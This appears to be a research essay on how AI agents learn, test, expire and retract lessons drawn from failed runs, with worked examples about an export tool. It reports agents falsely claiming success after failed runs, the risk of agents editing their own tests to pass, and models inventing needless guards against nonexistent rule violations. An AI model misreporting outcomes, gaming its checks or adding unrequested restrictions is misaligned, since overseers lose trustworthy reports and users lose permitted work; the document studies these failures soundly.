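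The test can also reject good lessons by chance. Suppose the agent attempts each falsification and regression probe once with the lesson and once without, and has a 95% chance of solving it either way. On any one probe, it will succeed without the lesson and fail with it 4.75% of the time. A single such drop among the 32 probes is enough for rejection, so the test would reject a harmless lesson about 79% of the time. Averaging several attempts makes this worse, because the default setting counts an average drop of any size as a falsification failure. Using the same random seeds for both attempts helps, and Tang and colleagues do this where the environment allows it. Where it doesn't, the test needs some tolerance for small drops.

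The gain requirement, by contrast, can accept a useless lesson by chance. If the agent solves each target probe 60% of the time with or without the lesson, it will solve more of eight probes with the lesson than without it about 40% of the time.

Testing also takes many runs. Trying each of 40 probes with and without a lesson takes 80 runs, so testing three proposed lessons takes 240. That may be reasonable for a rule that will affect thousands of jobs, but it is far too much for a note about one export.

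### Cheaper tests

*SEDM* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) compares runs with and without a proposed memory on only a few tasks. The original version replayed the task the memory came from, which can overestimate the memory's value because the agent has already seen that task. A stricter version uses the most similar tasks from a separate set and rejects any memory that contains the answer to a test task. If the results tie, the memory gets a small starting weight, so the agent can still retrieve it and gather more evidence. The stricter version also discards memories from tasks the agent failed, so a developer who wants lessons from failures would have to change that rule.

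*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the harness. It groups failures that share a cause, then has the model propose small edits. It divides the tasks into two sets and shows the model failures from only one. It keeps an edit if the number of passes rises in at least one set and falls in neither. All nine combinations of model and benchmark improved on both sets. For example, one model's pass rate on terminal tasks rose from 42.2% to 53.9%.

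This rule can accept a rise no larger than chance would produce. On the terminal benchmark, each version of the harness gets 128 attempts across both sets, and one extra pass can decide whether an edit is kept. An edit with no effect has about an even chance of avoiding a drop on each set, so it would pass the rule a little over a quarter of the time. The hidden set is also used to choose the edits, so improvement on it is not independent proof that the final harness is better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes would need a stronger test.

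*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends two further precautions. The tests and logs should be in read-only storage outside the agent's reach, so that it can't pass by editing them. The system should also confirm that new code ran during the test, because an unused edit can pass by luck. Written lessons need the same check, because if the agent ignored the note in every probe, the results don't show whether its advice is good.

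WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, doesn't require test runs before storing a lesson, but it links each lesson to a summary and the full record of the run behind it. The agent is supposed to open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or came from a failed run. In one case, another memory system stored the rule that a household lamp task was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The original run contradicted this rule, and the agent that followed it failed a task it could solve without memory.

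Lee and colleagues used a model to examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The model traced 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed, most often because the item was wrong. Agents that had only the lessons failed 6.5% of the tasks they normally solved without memory. When agents could also read the runs the lessons came from, that rate fell to 4.5%, and the average score rose from 87.0 to 90.2. These agents were also told to check the runs, so the instruction may explain part of the improvement.

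Setting different standards for different kinds of statement takes even less effort. Owolabi, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *When to Remember, When to Abstain*, studied 4,715 facts that a memory system had inferred about 100 invented users. A judging model found support in the source for 77.9% of statements about people's values and beliefs, but for 96.2% of the rest. When the system required higher confidence only for statements about values and beliefs, 4.0% of the statements it stored were unsupported, compared with 6.2% under a single standard. It also kept more of the well-supported facts.

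Lessons from failures may divide in a similar way. "Ellery returned a 503 on 4 March" is easy to confirm from the log, while "Ellery is unreliable" is an inference about causes. An agent could store the first kind freely and require much more evidence for the second. Owolabi and colleagues didn't test lessons of this kind, and a lesson can be supported by its source without being useful.

### When there is no verifier

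For many tasks, such as writing a weekly sales summary for a manager, no program can check whether the result is good. A model's judgement can replace the verifier, but in the experiment by Tang and colleagues this raised the share of harmful lessons from 3.6% to 9.4%.

An agent can often check part of a result. For example, a program can check that a summary's totals match the tills, even though no test can determine whether the summary is insightful. If the lesson is "take totals from the final export", that partial check is enough to test it. After changing a record, the agent can read it back and compare it with the request.

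If the agent can't check a lesson even partially, it can save a record of what happened without adding a general rule. Suppose the manager asks for a shorter summary one week. The agent can note the request and its date, then ask whether it applies every week, since the manager's answer is better evidence than the agent's guess.

### Why a lesson of avoidance is hard to correct

Some false lessons will get past any test, so an agent also needs a way to remove them. This is hardest when the lesson is to avoid something. An agent that adds a time zone to every Ellery call gets new evidence about that habit each night, but if it stops using Ellery, it gets no more evidence about Ellery.

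A learner that repeats what worked and avoids what didn't will correct its overestimates, because it keeps trying the options it thinks are good. It won't correct its underestimates, because it stops trying the options it thinks are bad. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards wouldn't sit on a cold one either.

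Suppose many agents each try Ellery without a log. They keep using it if the first run succeeds and give it up for good if the first run fails. About 84% succeed, continue and eventually learn the true success rate of 84%. The other 16% are left with an estimate of zero. The average estimate is 71%, and no agent overestimates Ellery's success rate in the end.

Denrell shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) that the bias remains even when a bad impression leads to fewer later trials of the option rather than none. For example, customers avoid products with bad online reviews, so those products get few new reviews that could correct the old ones.

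Denrell and March found that slower learning and less reliable memory both reduce the bias, because the learner goes back to options it had rejected. But it also stays longer with options that really are bad. An expiry date on a lesson is a deliberate form of forgetting and has the same drawback.

### How true lessons become false

A lesson can also be correct when the agent stores it and wrong later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with six models and simple calendar, task-list and mail services. An agent first completed a task, then did a similar one after the service had changed without notice. In one case, the calendar's "attendees" field had been renamed "guests". The agent used the old name, even though the tool definition in its context had the new one. The calendar accepted the request and saved the event with no participants, and the agent reported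 success.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience with the current version raised this to 100%, but experience with the other version lowered it to 23%.

When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. If a memory system relied on those reports, it would raise its rating of the outdated lesson after nearly every failure. Announcing the change barely helped. Reading back the stored result helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

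### Expiry dates and retrials

*Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) points out that memory systems usually decide whether an entry is valid when they write it, but don't specify when it stops being valid. The agent can add an expiry condition itself. A lesson to avoid Ellery could expire after two weeks, or as soon as Ellery's version number changes. The harness should then stop showing the lesson until it has been rechecked, because announcing a change had so little effect in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

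If a lesson is to avoid an option, rechecking it has to include using that option. Using the earlier figures, suppose the agent has switched to Zanric and tries Ellery once a week. If Ellery stays broken all year, these trials add about 26 manual re-runs. If Ellery is working normally and the agent never tries it again, the unnecessary switch adds about 87. The agent could also run the trials by exporting a second copy through Ellery to a test folder, so that a failure would affect no one.

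One successful trial can be enough to justify switching back to Ellery. After three failures in a row, the probability that Ellery was broken was 79%. A success is 8.4 times as likely from a healthy Ellery as from a broken one, so one success lowers that probability to 31%. Ellery becomes the better choice again once the probability falls below 32%.

Rechecking everything all the time would waste effort. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, calculate what a check is worth. Let q be the probability that a stored belief is out of date, L the loss from relying on it when it is, and G the gain forgone by setting it aside when it is still true. Then:

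value of a check = the smaller of q × L and (1 − q) × G

Relying on the belief that Ellery works normally when it is actually broken adds 0.504 re-runs a night compared with using Zanric. Setting Ellery aside when it is healthy adds 0.238. A check that showed for certain whether Ellery is broken would save 0.05 re-runs a night when q, the probability that it is broken, is 10%, 0.16 when q is 32%, and 0.05 when q is 79%. Checking therefore saves the most when the agent is closest to changing its mind, and it saves nothing if the agent is already certain.

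Wu and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where paths closed and settings changed without notice. An agent that never rechecked its notes succeeded on 85.8% of the relevant steps while the notes were true and on 6.3% once they were false. With no limit on checking, their system spent 11.0% of its steps on checks and did better than a system that checked at every doubt, which spent 70.7%. The world was scripted and the model was small, so the exact savings may not carry over.

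Their system also keeps tracking beliefs it has set aside. If another task happens to produce evidence about one, the system uses that evidence without extra work. Similarly, an export agent that had stopped using Ellery could learn from another team's successful Ellery run.

### Counting violations

Stored lessons that remain in use need a running record of whether they work. In the system by Tang and colleagues, each use updates a violation score:

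new score = ρ × old score + (1 − ρ) × V

V is 1 if the lesson didn't have its expected effect (a violation) and 0 if it did. When the score rises above 0.10, the system stops retrieving the lesson but keeps it in an archive. The value of ρ sets how long past violations affect the score, and it makes a large difference to when a lesson is removed. With ρ = 0.9, any second violation removes the lesson, however many successes came in between. With ρ = 0.98, a lesson with no earlier violations stays until its sixth violation in a row.

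Simple success rates react too slowly when a skill stops working. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) rates a skill by (passes + 1) / (trials + 2). After 100 passes and then 20 failures in a row, that rating is still 83%. *Many Steps into One* (2026) treats removal rules as ways of detecting change, and criticizes tallies that are never reset. Hao and colleagues retire an active rule when each of its last three comparisons showed worse results with the rule than without it. A retired rule can return on trial if it helps once the system has added conditions for when to use it.

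A violation can also be due to chance. If Ellery returns a 503 on a night when the agent correctly sent a time zone, the failure is not evidence against the time-zone lesson. The system should count a violation only if the precondition held, the agent followed the lesson, and nothing unrelated explains the failure. It should get the outcome from a verifier, because the agents in *Experience Rot* often reported failures as successes.

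### Keeping a history that people can undo

Deleting a lesson removes the evidence of why the agent adopted it, and the agent may learn it again. It is better to stop retrieving the lesson but keep it on file with its source run, test results, violations and reason for removal. A person can then see why the agent changed its behaviour and reverse the decision.

Developers also need to choose how much to undo. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier version of a single memory. This keeps the good lessons, but it also keeps any notes the agent based on the bad one. The ChronoMem system saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write, and a person can ask in ordinary language to go back to an earlier state. Going back removes all the later notes, including the good ones. If each note lists the notes and runs it came from, a developer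 can remove a false lesson and review only what depended on it.

Neither kind of rollback reverses what the agent did outside its memory. If a false lesson about time zones caused three weeks of incomplete exports, restoring the old notes won't fill in the missing sales. The history should also list every run that used the lesson, so that someone can find and rerun those exports.

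## Training a model to hold back from weak lessons

The tests, expiry dates and rollbacks described so far all work from outside the model. They would be needed less if the model wrote fewer weak lessons. Rewording the instruction for writing lessons helps some models, but only in harnesses that include the new wording. Training could give a model the tendency to hold back from weak lessons without being told to.

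Researchers have trained models to manage a memory store, to reject stored memories that don't fit, and to copy an ideal Bayesian reasoner. But none of the experiments below trained a model to draw no lesson from a chance failure while still learning from a diagnostic one.

### Rewarding a write by later answers

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model that maintains a store of facts from conversations. For each new piece of information, the model adds an entry, updates one, deletes one or does nothing. A second model, which stays fixed during this stage, then uses the store to answer a question. The first model gets a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise.

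In one conversation, a man says he has adopted a dog called Buddy and later mentions adopting another called Scout. The untrained model treated this as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, while the trained model updated it to include both dogs.

Yan and colleagues trained their system on only 152 questions. With both of its models trained, it scored 62.7 out of 100 on 1,307 test questions, as graded by a judging model. Mem0, an existing memory system, scored 45.7, and a version of their system that learned by copying GPT-5's choices scored 58.8. But a version trained with a second reinforcement learning algorithm scored 57.5, slightly below the copying version, so the advantage over copying depends on the algorithm.

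In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to insert, update and delete memories. The main reward is the share of questions that a fixed system answers correctly from the finished memory store, and every write receives the same amount. If the system answers eight of ten questions correctly, each write receives 0.8, even if no answer used it. Training raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.642.

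Wang and colleagues also gave a small reward for brevity, equal to 1 minus the ratio of the memory's length to the source's, so an empty memory earns the full reward. A model that learns to write less can easily drop information it needs. Raising the reward's weight from 0.05 to 0.4 shrank the average memory from 7,900 tokens to 3,600 and lowered the score from 0.642 to 0.509. On one classification task, a weight of 0.2 cut the memory from 6,500 tokens to 800 and the score from 0.658 to 0.176.

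Both systems mostly store what people or documents have stated, such as "Andrew adopted a dog." A lesson like "Ellery is unreliable" is instead an agent's own conclusion, and it may never have been true. Wang and colleagues also left out tasks that require revising contradictory memories, because they found no realistic tests for them. Neither system therefore had to learn which of its own conclusions might be wrong.

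### Why a single write is hard to credit

Suppose an agent saves the time-zone note and then does 20 more tasks. The note raises the success rate from 60% to 75% on two of them and has no effect on the other 18, which succeed 60% of the time. On average, the note adds 0.3 successes, while chance typically moves the total by about 2.2. By the earlier calculation for testing lessons, detecting the note's effect from the totals would take about 830 runs of the whole sequence with the note and 830 without it. Counting only the two relevant tasks would reduce that to about 75 of each.

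*Mem-T* (2026) describes the same difficulty. Building a memory can take hundreds of steps, the reward comes only with later questions, and most of those questions are unrelated to any given entry. The method looks back from a successful answer and rewards the writes whose entries contributed to it. This assigns credit well, but it can't directly reward a decision not to write, because that decision leaves no entry to trace.

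If one attempt saves a false lesson in its first session and another doesn't, they start the second session with different memory stores, so comparing their second-session rewards is no longer fair. *Memory-R2* (2026) criticizes Memory-R1 and Mem-α for not dealing with this.

Other systems give the writer more detailed or more direct feedback:

- *MemReader* (2026) scores individual steps for format, choice of action, content and efficiency. The model gets feedback sooner, but someone needs a standard for the right action.
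- *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) passes the rewards from later tasks back to earlier steps, including those that wrote memory files, without reducing them for the delay.
- *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) trains only the writer. It links outcomes to particular writes and penalizes growth of the store.

The method in *Learning What to Remember* (2026) is the best fit for training a model to hold back. It scores each rewrite of the memory by comparing later results using the memory from before and after the rewrite. Leaving the notes alone scores zero and a harmful rewrite scores below zero, so holding back can be the better choice. Training with the full method reduced the number of rewrites that helped with the current document but hurt on later ones, while keeping rewrites that hurt at first but helped later. The method was tested on extracting facts from documents, so it still needs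 a test on lessons from failed runs.

### Whether training has made models more selective

Reinforcement learning can make a model write to memory more often. In *AtomMem* (2026), training on question answering sharply increased how often the model created, updated and deleted entries. Removing the delete action made little difference, because these tasks mostly involved collecting facts that didn't conflict. Deletion should matter more for an agent's lessons, which do conflict and go out of date.

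*MemHarness* (2026) trains an agent to use a retrieved memory as it is, adapt it or reject it. After training, the agent rejected 8.7% of memories on ALFWorld's household tasks and 56.0% on WebShop's shopping tasks. The researchers then changed small facts so that the situation no longer matched the memory, but rejections rose only from 0.6% to 6.4% on ALFWorld and from 72.1% to 78.8% on WebShop. Adapting the memory may sometimes have been the right response, but the agent still seems to have learned how far to trust memories in each environment better than it learned to recognize the ones that didn't fit.

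### Learning a memory policy from feedback

A model can also learn a rule for what to remember and store that rule as text. In *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 297 memory designs for agents that handle images, video and other media. They found that systems often update their memories but, once deployed, seldom change the policy that governs those updates.

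In *AdaMem*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that does change. They wrote five ten-week stories in which a user talks with six people and wants to remember different things about each, such as a manager's final decisions or an engineer's technical conclusions. Every week, the system answered ten questions, received corrections and revised its written policies. Explicit feedback stated what the user wanted remembered, while implicit feedback gave only the correct answers.

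With explicit feedback, 56.8% of substantive policy changes moved toward the user's real preference, compared with 37.1% with implicit feedback. Of the changes made from implicit feedback, 46.1% moved away from that preference, so they were more likely to make the policy worse than better. A failed run is usually closer to implicit feedback, because the agent learns that the result was wrong but has to guess what to change.

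Improving the policy didn't ensure that the model followed it. By the tenth week, the policies learned from explicit feedback scored 95.0% on agreement with the user's preferences. The model kept 93.6% of the details it was meant to store, but left out only 20.1% of those it was meant to ignore, compared with 10.9% for Mem0. An agent could likewise learn the rule "don't save lessons from one-off errors" and go on saving them, so training has to reward what the agent saves as well as the rule it can state.

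The overall benefit was also modest. Average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.35% in the main test. In a separate test with 20 stories, the gain was 1.45 points, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to 3.25.

### What newer Claude models choose to keep

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how Claude models decide what is worth remembering before they know what comes next. In one experiment, the models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, compares the folders after about ten thousand steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files, including one for every battle, and had earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. It saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out facts the screen already showed.

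The older model's notes kept going out of date, and maintaining them took time away from playing. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move. But Fable 5 is a much stronger model overall, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its progress came from better notes. It also doesn't show which part of its training made it more selective.

Even Fable 5's short notes may include a false lesson. After seven balls in a row failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and caught one immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. It had seen many failures by then, but only one success suggested that changing the timing helped. If each ball had a one-in-three chance of working regardless of timing, seven failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time,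 and the next ball would still work a third of the time.

In another experiment, Claude answered database questions, learned the correct answers and could save notes for later sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly saved untested guesses about why it had been wrong, while Opus 5 usually saved a rule and how it knew the rule was correct. When told to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory, possibly because failures alone don't show how often an approach works.

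*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports that detailed instructions helped older models more than newer ones, raising one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. Without a reminder, Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering about nine times in ten, while Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time. Models can therefore learn to follow some good memory habits without being told, though these results don't distinguish failures caused by chance from those that reveal a real problem.

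### Copying a Bayesian reasoner

The missing skill is judging how much one outcome should change a belief. Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on this skill in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user chooses. The user has hidden preferences about features such as price and travel time. A separate program starts with probabilities for all possible preferences and updates them by Bayes' rule after every choice.

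The researchers trained some models to copy this Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and others to copy a teacher that always gave the right answer. The models that copied the Bayesian program did better, and they carried the skill over to hotel recommendations and online shopping, which they hadn't been trained on. The always-correct teacher recommends the right flight even when the evidence so far couldn't support that choice, while the Bayesian program shows how to reason from the evidence available.

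For the export agent, a Bayesian teacher would label the first 503 with a 10% chance that Ellery is broken, while a teacher with hindsight would label it "broken" or "healthy". The hindsight labels also average out to 10%, but after 100 examples their average would still typically be off by about three percentage points. The Bayesian label gives the 10% figure in one example. Computing it requires a simulated world in which the designer knows how often tools break, and the model would learn the wrong amount of caution if the simulation's assumptions were wrong.

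Models may need the most help with their starting beliefs. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their errors came from poor starting beliefs. A poor starting belief could also produce a false lesson about Ellery. If the agent started from a 20% chance of a breakdown instead of 2%, a correct update after one failure would raise that to 59%, and the agent would switch to Zanric.

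### Learning how to learn over many episodes

Meta-learning trains a model on many problems so that it gets better at learning from new ones. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on choice tasks in which the odds could change. After training, they fixed its weights and gave it new tasks. The network reacted more strongly to new outcomes when the odds changed often than when they were stable, as people did in the experiment by Behrens and colleagues.

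An episode for the export agent could be a simulated month, with Ellery healthy in some months and broken in others. The reward would be the number of manual re-runs avoided that month. A false lesson saved on the third night would lower the reward through its effect on the remaining 27 nights, and nobody would need to label it as false. But longer episodes bring back the credit problem, because a month's total also depends on many other decisions and on luck. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls such delayed credit the main obstacle to learning what to store.

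### Rewarding honest doubt

An agent could state how likely a lesson is to hold, and training could reward it for accurate probabilities. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the lesson held and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the agent states q, its expected score is:

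p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent can't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when q equals p. The agent therefore does best by stating its honest estimate, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The table compares the Brier score with a rule whose penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, for a lesson with a 10% chance of holding.

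| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The plain difference rewards the agent for claiming that the lesson is certainly false. The Brier score penalizes the agent more for being wrongly certain that the lesson is true or false than for honestly reporting doubt.

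The designer also has to choose the questions. If training scores only the lessons the agent decides to write, the agent can score well with safe statements such as "exports sometimes fail". A fixed question works better, such as whether Ellery will fail on more than half of the next 30 nights. AdaMem's model didn't reliably follow its own policies, so a second reward should depend on whether the agent's stored lesson improves later runs.

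### A proposed training set

The following proposed training set is untested. It combines good and bad decisions with chance and diagnostic failures. Every case ends with the same 503 error, so the model can't choose the answer from the message alone.

| Decision | The 503 came from a brief outage | The 503 came because the provider is closing the route |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the tool with the better record | No change | Stop using the route, although the choice was sound at the time |
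| The agent ignored the log and chose the worse tool | Check the log before choosing, which would be good advice even without the failure | Stop using the route and check the log before choosing |

The evidence that separates the two columns would appear elsewhere in the record, such as in a status page or a test call. In some cases the designer would remove that evidence, and the model should then state a probability and save the dated event or set a temporary hold instead of writing a rule.

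The tools should swap names between cases so that the model doesn't learn to distrust the name "Zanric". Some chance failures should look alarming, with long error reports, and some diagnostic failures should look mild, like the export that finished without the evening sales. The training set also needs successful runs, including some that succeeded by luck after bad decisions, so that the model learns to judge the decision as well as the result.

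A simulator could score each answer by running the next 30 nights with and without the lesson, so making no change scores zero. With the earlier figures for Ellery, switching to Zanric saves about 15.1 manual re-runs if Ellery stays broken and adds about 7.1 if Ellery is healthy.

### A model that never updates

With this scoring, the mix of cases strongly affects what the model learns. If 10% of the failures are diagnostic, switching after every failure adds 4.9 re-runs per case on average, so a model that can't yet tell the cases apart will learn to do nothing. If half are diagnostic, switching every time saves 4.0 re-runs per case, and the same model will learn to switch after every failure. At about 32%, neither habit does better than the other, so the model can improve only by telling the cases apart.

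Real breakdowns are much rarer than that, and a model trained on this mix could come to expect too many. Each case should therefore include a history from which the model can estimate how often faults occur, and that rate should vary between cases so that the model can't rely on a memorized figure.

Once a model has learned to do nothing, training may not be able to correct it. In the group-relative method described earlier, the model learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task. If all eight attempts at a diagnostic case end in "no change", they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that writes a lesson in only 1% of attempts has a 7.7% chance of writing at least one in eight attempts. This is another example of the hot stove effect, because the model avoids the action that could show it was wrong.

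The designer can reduce this risk by supplying some attempts in which the agent does write the correct lesson, or by having the model first copy a Bayesian teacher. The designer should also track false lessons and missed lessons separately, because a drop in false lessons is an improvement only if the model still learns from diagnostic failures. Because this training changes the weights, the designer has to check that it hasn't damaged other abilities.

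### Training on cases or on reasons

A model might learn restraint about exports and still write rash lessons about failing code tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with ethical behaviour in older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explain Claude's values, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped.

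By analogy, a model could practise advising an operator whose export has just failed. It would explain why one failure in six nights is normal for Ellery, what a real breakdown would look like, and which check would distinguish the two. The same kind of explanation applies equally to code tests and customer service. But a model can learn to give good advice and still not follow it.

Such a disposition may not generalize widely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best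 methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of these problems already had public benchmarks to train against, and there are none for restraint about lessons.

The Bayesian teaching results also suggest that what a model learns from cases can transfer if the cases show how to handle uncertainty. A direct comparison would train one copy of a model on the proposed cases, another on explanations and a third on both, using the same amount of text for each. Testing all three on kinds of work that were not in the training would show which approach transfers best.

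## Checking whether an agent holds back for the right reasons

To tell whether a model holds back out of good judgement or reluctance to learn, a tester needs some failures that happened by chance and some that reveal a real fault, and has to know which are which.

### Two error rates and a measure of judgement

The false-lesson rate is the share of chance failures after which the agent makes a lasting change. The missed-lesson rate is the share of diagnostic failures after which it makes none. A two-night hold or a dated record of a 503 shouldn't count as a lasting change, because neither commits the agent to anything for long. If the agent names the wrong cause of a diagnostic failure, the tester should count the lesson as missed, because the failure will happen again.

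Suppose three agents each face 100 diagnostic failures and 100 chance failures.

| Agent | Diagnostic failures it learns from | Chance failures it learns from | Missed-lesson rate | False-lesson rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2.12 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 50% | 2% | 2.05 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Agent B looks the most careful, but it misses half of the true lessons. The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes:

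d′ = z(share of diagnostic failures learned from) − z(share of chance failures learned from)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05. For Agent A, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and for Agent B it is 0 + 2.05 = 2.05. With 100 cases of each kind, the two values would have to differ by about 0.75 to make chance an unlikely explanation. So A and B distinguish the two kinds of failure about equally well, but B has a stricter threshold. If A's threshold were raised until it learned only 2 false lessons, it would still learn about 53 true ones. The formula assumes that the evidence follows bell curves of equal width for both kinds of failure, which may not hold in practice.

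An agent that never learns has a false-lesson rate of zero and a missed-lesson rate of 100%. d′ is undefined at these rates, so a tester should always report both rates alongside it.

The better threshold depends on how common diagnostic failures are. By the earlier figures, a correct switch to Zanric saves 15.1 manual re-runs over 30 nights and a mistaken one adds 7.1. On the 200 test cases, A would save about 1,140 re-runs and B about 740. But if only 100 of 1,000 real failures are diagnostic, A learns 80 true lessons and 90 false ones, while B learns 50 true and 18 false. B then saves about 630 re-runs and A about 570. A developer could reasonably choose B for this job, even though its judgement is no better.

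### A test whose right answer is to do nothing

*Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model improves the harness of an agent that plays a simple board game. The model reads a log of games and chooses which of four pieces of code to switch on. One of them blocks a "special-rule violation", meaning illegal castling, which the game's move generator can't produce. In the main test, every move in the log is legal and marked as legal, so the model should leave this guard off. Ordinary code checks any violation the model cites, so the result doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

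Five models had 12 runs each on three kinds of log.

| Log | Runs in which the model switched on the castling guard |
|---|---|
| Illegal castling moves inserted by the researchers | 60 of 60 |
| All moves legal, no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| All moves legal, but some games happen to repeat a square | 15 of 60 |

In the 15 runs, the models' explanation was that the repeated moves "likely violate a special-rule", but the game has no such rule. Eleven of the runs were from GLM-5.1, three from Qwen3.7 Max and one from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other two models never added the guard without a real violation.

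GLM-5.1 added the guard in all 12 runs with a real violation, in none of the 12 with a plain log, and in 11 of the 12 with the harmless pattern. If the plain logs had been the only cases with nothing to fix, GLM-5.1 would have scored perfectly. A test of lessons about Ellery should therefore include chance failures that look meaningful, such as three 503s that all fell on a Monday.

The models invented a violation in these single proposals only when three conditions coincided:

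- The pattern resembled a familiar rule. Many board games restrict repeated positions, and a deliberately planted repeated square led to 13 false guards in 60 runs. Three patterns with no such association, such as moves that share a column, led to none in 180.
- The rules might have been incomplete. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the rule set was complete and the legality marks were authoritative, the count fell from 15 to 0.
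- The instruction assumed that something had failed. It told the models that they were looking at "failing games". A neutral version, which asked for guards "warranted by these episodes", also reduced the count to 0.

A count of zero in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. The effect of the neutral instruction is consistent with what Nakayashiki found using neutral wording.

### Why counting suppressed failures misses the error

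Many systems that edit their own harness keep an edit if it reduces the number of observed failures. In this test, the score is the share of games with no failures left once the guards are on. A log without failures scores 100% with or without a useless guard, so the score gives no reason to reject the guard or remove it later.

Wang and colleagues tried three acceptance rules over four rounds of edits, in which any guard the system accepted stayed for good.

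| Rule for accepting a guard | Sequences with the castling guard after four rounds |
|---|---|
| The score doesn't fall | 11 of 60 |
| The score rises | 2 of 60 |
| The guard fixes a cited failure that the checking code confirms | 0 of 60 |

The researchers tested the second rule on a log that also contained real failures, and in two sequences the useless guard got in bundled with real fixes. The third rule kept both real fixes in all 60 sequences. It corresponds to requiring every lesson to cite a confirmed failure, which is a weaker test than the probes described earlier but much easier to meet.

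The instruction in these sequences was neutral, yet some models added the guard. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the task of adding guards round after round. DeepSeek V4 Flash never invented a violation in the single proposals but did so in 5 of its 12 sequences, while GLM-5.1 invented violations less often in the sequences, dropping from 11 of 12 runs to 5. A model's restraint in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

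The castling guard blocked no legal moves, so it only added clutter, whereas a false lesson about Ellery leads to extra manual re-runs. The experiment also covers only one small game. Wang and colleagues caution that needless fixes are hard to measure. A security version of their test seemed to show needless fixes in up to 98% of runs, but the effect disappeared after they corrected flaws in the design.

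### Repeating the test in a different order

A test of a learning agent has to cover more than one run, because early lessons affect everything that follows. In the re-evaluation of Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank described earlier, Ye and colleagues measured how much results varied across three identical runs. They compared each method with an agent without memory on 12 groups of tasks. Results varied more with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons and less in 5. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so no single comparison means much, but the overall pattern of greater variation with memory is fairly clear.

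Task order matters too, since shuffling the tasks turned ReasoningBank's small gain on WebArena into a loss of 4.5 points. The usual order starts with easier tasks in all three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted. In two of them, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks but fewer than 40% of those after task 150. In a shuffled order, an agent gets hard tasks sooner and probably writes more of its first lessons after failures. This could explain part of the loss, although the researchers didn't test it separately.

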